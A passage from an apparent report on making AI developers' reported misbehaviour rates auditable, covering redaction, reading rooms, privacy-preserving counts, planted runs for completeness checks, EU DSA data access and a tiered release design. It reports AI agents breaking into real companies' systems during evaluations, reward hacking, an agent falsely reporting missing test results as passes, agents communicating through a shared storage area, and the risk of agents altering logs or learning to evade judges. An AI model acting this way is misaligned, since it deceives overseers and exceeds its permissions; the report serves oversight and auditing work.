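Suppose two developers' models both cheat in 3% of runs, but one developer's judge catches 90% of the cheating and the other's catches 30%. If neither judge raises false alarms, the first developer will report 2.7% and the second 0.9%. Customers may then prefer the second model because its developer missed more of the cheating.

Something similar happened with security incidents in 2026. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the three break-ins by Claude models mentioned earlier and encouraged other developers to review their own transcripts. Willison (2026) notes that Google also knew in July that its model had broken into real companies' systems, but did not disclose this until The Wall Street Journal asked. Google said that its model had caused no harm and had stopped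 after identifying the systems as real. Before Google's disclosure, anyone comparing public reports would have seen incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic but not these incidents at Google.

Evaluators have made concessions to keep companies involved. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR let each company leave the exercise without a public announcement and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Both choices probably made it easier for companies to take part, but readers cannot tell whether another company joined and then left because its results were bad.

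This is mainly an objection to voluntary reporting without common standards. If both developers in the example also had to report how much cheating their judges caught, the correction formula for judges' errors would give 3% for each, and the more careful developer would lose nothing.

### Redaction and paraphrase

A redaction is much less damaging if the developer gives a reason for it, such as personal data or a working exploit, and an independent reviewer has read the original. For example, METR (2026) reviewed the unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and described what Anthropic had removed from the public version.

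Redacting what the auditors can read weakens the audit far more. Suppose the developer withholds 10 of the 200 unflagged transcripts in the relabeling sample, and the auditors find no cheating in the other 190. If the model had cheated in all 10 withheld runs, the sample would imply about 98 missed cases among the 1,970 unflagged runs, for a true rate of 6.4%. The auditors could no longer rule out that the new model is worse than the previous one. Redactions should therefore apply only to what auditors publish.

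Paraphrasing reasoning preserves more information than deleting it. METR put paraphrased reasoning in curly brackets to distinguish it from direct quotation. But small changes in wording can change a reader's judgment about intent. In the earlier example, an agent saw 31 tests finish and reported 40 passes. The paraphrase "{The agent decides to report the nine missing results as passes}" preserves the evidence of deception, which would be lost if the paraphrase were "{The agent reviews the results and reports success}". Auditors could measure this loss by having one group label the raw reasoning and another label the paraphrases, then publishing how many verdicts differ.

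### Consented and synthetic conversations

Researchers can avoid most privacy problems by using conversations that people have agreed to share, as in WildChat. However, people who agree to share their chats may use a model differently from those who don't. A misbehavior rate from these conversations is also an independent measurement, so it cannot confirm a rate the developer calculated from other people's conversations.

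A developer could instead have a model rewrite private conversations with invented names, companies and files. But the rewrite might remove whatever caused the misbehavior. If an agent deleted a colleague's work because it was in a folder called "old", a rewrite that renamed the folder would leave the deletion unexplained. The developer could run its judge on both versions and publish the misbehavior rate for each, though outsiders would have to trust the developer's rate for the originals.

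### Reading rooms and delayed release

Auditors in a reading room can see everything but can't take any of it away. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards that other industries already use, including escorts, temporary accounts that expire automatically, and logs of every file a visitor opens. Because auditors still see all the evidence, they can fully recompute a rate. However, the process takes time for both the auditors and the developer's staff, and nobody outside the room can repeat the work.

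Reading rooms also make it harder to use an AI judge. An auditor who wanted a judge from a different company would normally have to send the transcripts to that company, which may be a competitor of the developer. Running a downloadable model on the developer's own machines would avoid this.

Delaying release works well for exploits and for methods that soon become common knowledge. It does little for privacy, because someone's medical history is still private years later. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI published, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets. Under those terms, evidence shared in September 2026 would stay confidential until September 2028, long after anyone needed it to choose a model. Tying the delay to an event, such as the repair of a vulnerability or the retirement of a test, would be better.

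### Sending the auditor's code to the developer's data

An auditor can also recount private records without reading them:

1. The developer describes the format of its records and provides a few invented examples.
2. The auditor writes a program that looks for cheating and tries it on the examples.
3. The developer's staff check that the program will not copy out any text.
4. The developer runs it on the real transcripts, and only the totals come out.

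The auditor has to trust the developer to run the program unchanged, unless it runs on the sealed hardware described earlier. Charnock and colleagues think such privacy-preserving tools probably need to become more efficient before developers can rely on them at scale.

Totals can be surprisingly informative. Suppose the developer's judge flagged 30 of the 2,000 runs, the auditor's program flags 40, and 25 runs are on both lists. If all the flags are correct and the two judges miss cases independently, the total number of cheating runs is about:

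30 × 40 / 25 = 48

That would be a rate of 2.4%. Two AI judges will often miss the same cases, which lowers this estimate, while false flags raise it. Auditors could largely resolve the false flags by reading the 45 flagged runs in a reading room, but they could not tell from totals alone which judge was right.

Totals can also leak private information. Someone who gets a count for all users, and then for all users except one, can work out whether the missing person's conversations were flagged. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each total. At a common setting (ε = 1), with one conversation per person, the noisy total would be within 3 of the true total 95% of the time. A count of 30 in 2,000 would usually come out between 27 and 33, or 1.35% to 1.65%, and this error is small compared with the sampling error. But answering 100 questions with the same overall protection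 would, under simple accounting, make the noise in each answer 100 times larger, and a count of 30 would be meaningless. Auditors therefore have to choose a few important questions in advance.

Some data holders refuse to release any total below about ten, which would be a bad rule for rare misbehavior. OpenAI's 34 severe flags for GPT-6 Astra average about three for each of 11 categories, so this rule could hide most of the breakdown. Neither precaution is needed for the hypothetical claim if its test transcripts contain no personal data.

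### Testing whether the data are complete

An auditor who sees only totals needs to know that the program ran on all the records. Some checks used for samples also work here, such as comparing the number of records with billing data. The auditor can also inspect the records that the developer's filter left out. For example, the storage area that the OpenAI agents used as a message board held about 20 million entries. METR worked with the 1.2 million that began with "zz", which was how the agents usually started a message. With an OpenAI researcher, it then examined the other 18.8 million and confirmed that they did not look like deliberate communication.

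Most of the excluded entries, however, seemed related to cheating on cybersecurity tasks. So although the filtered data were nearly complete for studying how the agents communicated, they would have been very incomplete for counting how often the agents tried to cheat. Auditors need to recheck completeness for each new question.

A stronger check is for the auditor to add scripted runs that cheat in known ways before the test begins, and later check whether the records include all of them. If the developer's system loses a share d of cheating runs, the chance that all k planted runs remain in the records is (1 − d)ᵏ. With 30 planted runs and a loss of 10%, this chance is about 4%, so the auditor would very probably notice. Detecting a loss of 1% with similar confidence would take about 300 planted runs. The planted runs have to look like ordinary ones, or a dishonest developer could keep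 them and drop others. For data from real use, auditors could plant conversations through ordinary customer accounts.

This method cannot help with a test that has already finished. It also works only if agents have not altered the logs. METR addressed this risk in October 2026, when it argued that developers should treat the tools that record agents' behavior as security-critical infrastructure.

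### Vetted researchers under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) already lets researchers request private data from very large online platforms and search engines to study systemic risks in the EU. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, defines these as services that 10% of the EU's population visit each month. Researchers apply through a central portal to a national regulator and have to show that they meet the law's conditions, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). The main advantage over the arrangements at AI companies is that a regulator decides who qualifies.

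The European process for giving vetted researchers access to Big Tech data has been slow to produce results. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that researchers had filed almost 50 requests by May 20, 2026, about seven months after the process began, and that none had yet led to access. A Commission official said that the process was improving. The day before, regulators had met with the companies to help launch the first requests (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). If access to AI developers' data took as long, a reported misbehavior rate could easily be out of date before researchers could check it.

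The Weizenbaum Institute's *Data Access for Researchers under the Data Services Act* points out that researchers must request specific data without knowing what the platforms collect, and must also arrange strict security and privacy protections themselves. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, summarizes a talk that called Article 40 helpful but imperfect. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don’t succeed*, draw on their own rejected request to advise later applicants.

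The system now also covers an AI product, ChatGPT, which the Commission designated as a very large search engine in August 2026. Bruns attributes this odd label partly to the law's lack of a category for AI platforms. Newly designated services have four months to comply, so researchers should be able to file requests about ChatGPT from around the end of 2026. They might ask how often it makes false claims to users in the EU. They probably could not get the 2,000 coding runs behind the invented claim, because those come from an internal test, not the designated service.

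### Standard reports

If every evaluation report had the same format, missing information would be easier to notice. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a structured summary that covers six topics:

- who the auditors are
- what they evaluated
- how they did it
- what access and resources they had
- how the developer chose and paid them
- who reviewed the work

For each of these, auditors would also state their justifications, assumptions and limitations. The card would list anything that would make the findings obsolete, such as further training of the model.

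Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on these points, from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive information). The average score was 0.86. Of the six topics, reports scored highest on what they evaluated (1.25) and lowest on access (0.35) and on how the auditors were chosen and paid (0.15). The scores measure how much the reports disclosed, not the quality of the evaluations, but access and payment are the facts readers most need to judge an auditor's independence.

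In its 2026 playbook, OpenAI recommends that outside evaluators report the claim they are testing, the tasks, the exact system, the budget, the methods for drawing out the model's abilities, and their checks for problems such as reward hacking. It illustrates why the checks matter with METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4. METR first estimated that the model could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours once METR stopped counting successes that came from reward hacking.

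The playbook makes these details subject to confidentiality and, according to a footnote, does not try to settle how outsiders should evaluate misalignment or models' tendencies. A cheating rate measures such a tendency, so OpenAI's list is a useful start but was not designed for this. The earlier *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?* (METR, June 2025) gives METR's views on the broader question of what information outsiders need about those risks. For a misbehavior rate, a standard report should also include the definition, the unit of counting, the judge's error rates for each model, and the number of verdicts that staff overrode.

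### A three-tier release for the invented claim

None of the sources proposes the tiered release below, which is this report's own design. It borrows the idea of an independent gatekeeper from Article 40 and the contents of a standard report from audit cards and OpenAI's playbook. It also draws on METR's data categories, which range from published material to company secrets, with hidden reasoning and private models' outputs in the second most sensitive category. Each item goes to the widest group that can have it without causing a specific harm. The table assumes that the developer wrote the tasks and that the transcripts contain no customer data.

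| Item, for both models | Who gets it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of cheating, with borderline examples | Public | Readers need it to interpret the rate |
| Counts of runs, flags and failed attempts for each task | Public | Totals reveal no training methods |
| Sampling protocol and registration date | Public | No strong objection applies |
| Judge's name, error rates and number of overrides | Public | Readers need them to correct the rate |
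| Share of empty reasoning traces and of runs with signs of test awareness | Public | Totals reveal no reasoning |
| Instructions, time limits, network rules and scaffold settings | Public | They affect the rate but contain no answers |
| Snapshot identifier, hash and changelog | Public | They reveal nothing useful about the weights |
| A random tenth of the tasks, with graders and transcripts but no raw reasoning | Public | Anyone can look for flaws, and the developer can retire these tasks |
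| A few sentences of reasoning from disputed runs | Public | They help readers judge intent but are little use for copying |
| The auditors' report, with a reason for each redaction | Public | Readers can see what the auditors could not publish |
| All other transcripts and labels, without raw reasoning | Vetted researchers, on the developer's server | A full recount needs them, but publication would leak the test |
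| The judge's prompt | Vetted researchers | Future models might learn from it how to avoid detection |
| Runs of the withheld tasks on request | Vetted researchers | They can replicate the test without seeing its code |
| Frozen research endpoint | Vetted researchers | Old models can have unrepaired security holes |
| Totals calculated from raw reasoning | Vetted researchers, by sending in code | They can study intent without copying the text |
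| Complete raw reasoning | Auditors, on site | Competitors could train on it |
| All environment and grader code | Auditors, on site | It contains answers and may reveal training methods |
| Server records, machine logs and discarded runs | Auditors, on site | They show whether the data are complete but expose internal systems |
| Individual overrides and interviews with staff | Auditors | They show how the developer made close decisions |
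| Transcripts with working exploits or credentials | Auditors, on site | They are dangerous until someone repairs the flaw |
| Model internals and records of training on similar tasks | Auditors, on site | They are the most valuable trade secrets |

The public could use the first tier to calculate uncertainty, notice when a definition changes, and compare models fairly. They could not confirm the rate, because a tenth of the tasks would include only about 3 of the 30 flagged runs. Vetted researchers could recount all 2,000 runs, though they might disagree with the developer about cases that depend on the model's reasoning. Auditors could resolve those cases and check that no runs were missing.

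The second tier must be safe even if someone leaks it. If each vetted researcher had a 1% chance of leaking something in a year, a group of 100 would have a 63% chance of at least one leak, so researchers in this tier get no raw reasoning or working exploits. A public body should choose the researchers, because a developer might exclude its critics. The developer should have everything ready on the day it publishes the rate, because it knows in advance which figures it will report, unlike a platform that receives an unexpected request under Article 40.

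Items can move to a wider tier when the reasons for protecting them expire. The developer could publish exploits once someone has fixed the flaws, and the remaining tasks once it retires the test. If the rate came from customers' conversations instead, the transcripts would move to the auditors' tier, vetted researchers would get only totals, and the public sample would come from people who had agreed to share their chats.

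If a developer still refuses to release an item, the public report should list it as withheld and give the reason, so that the omission counts against that developer and not against competitors that disclosed more.
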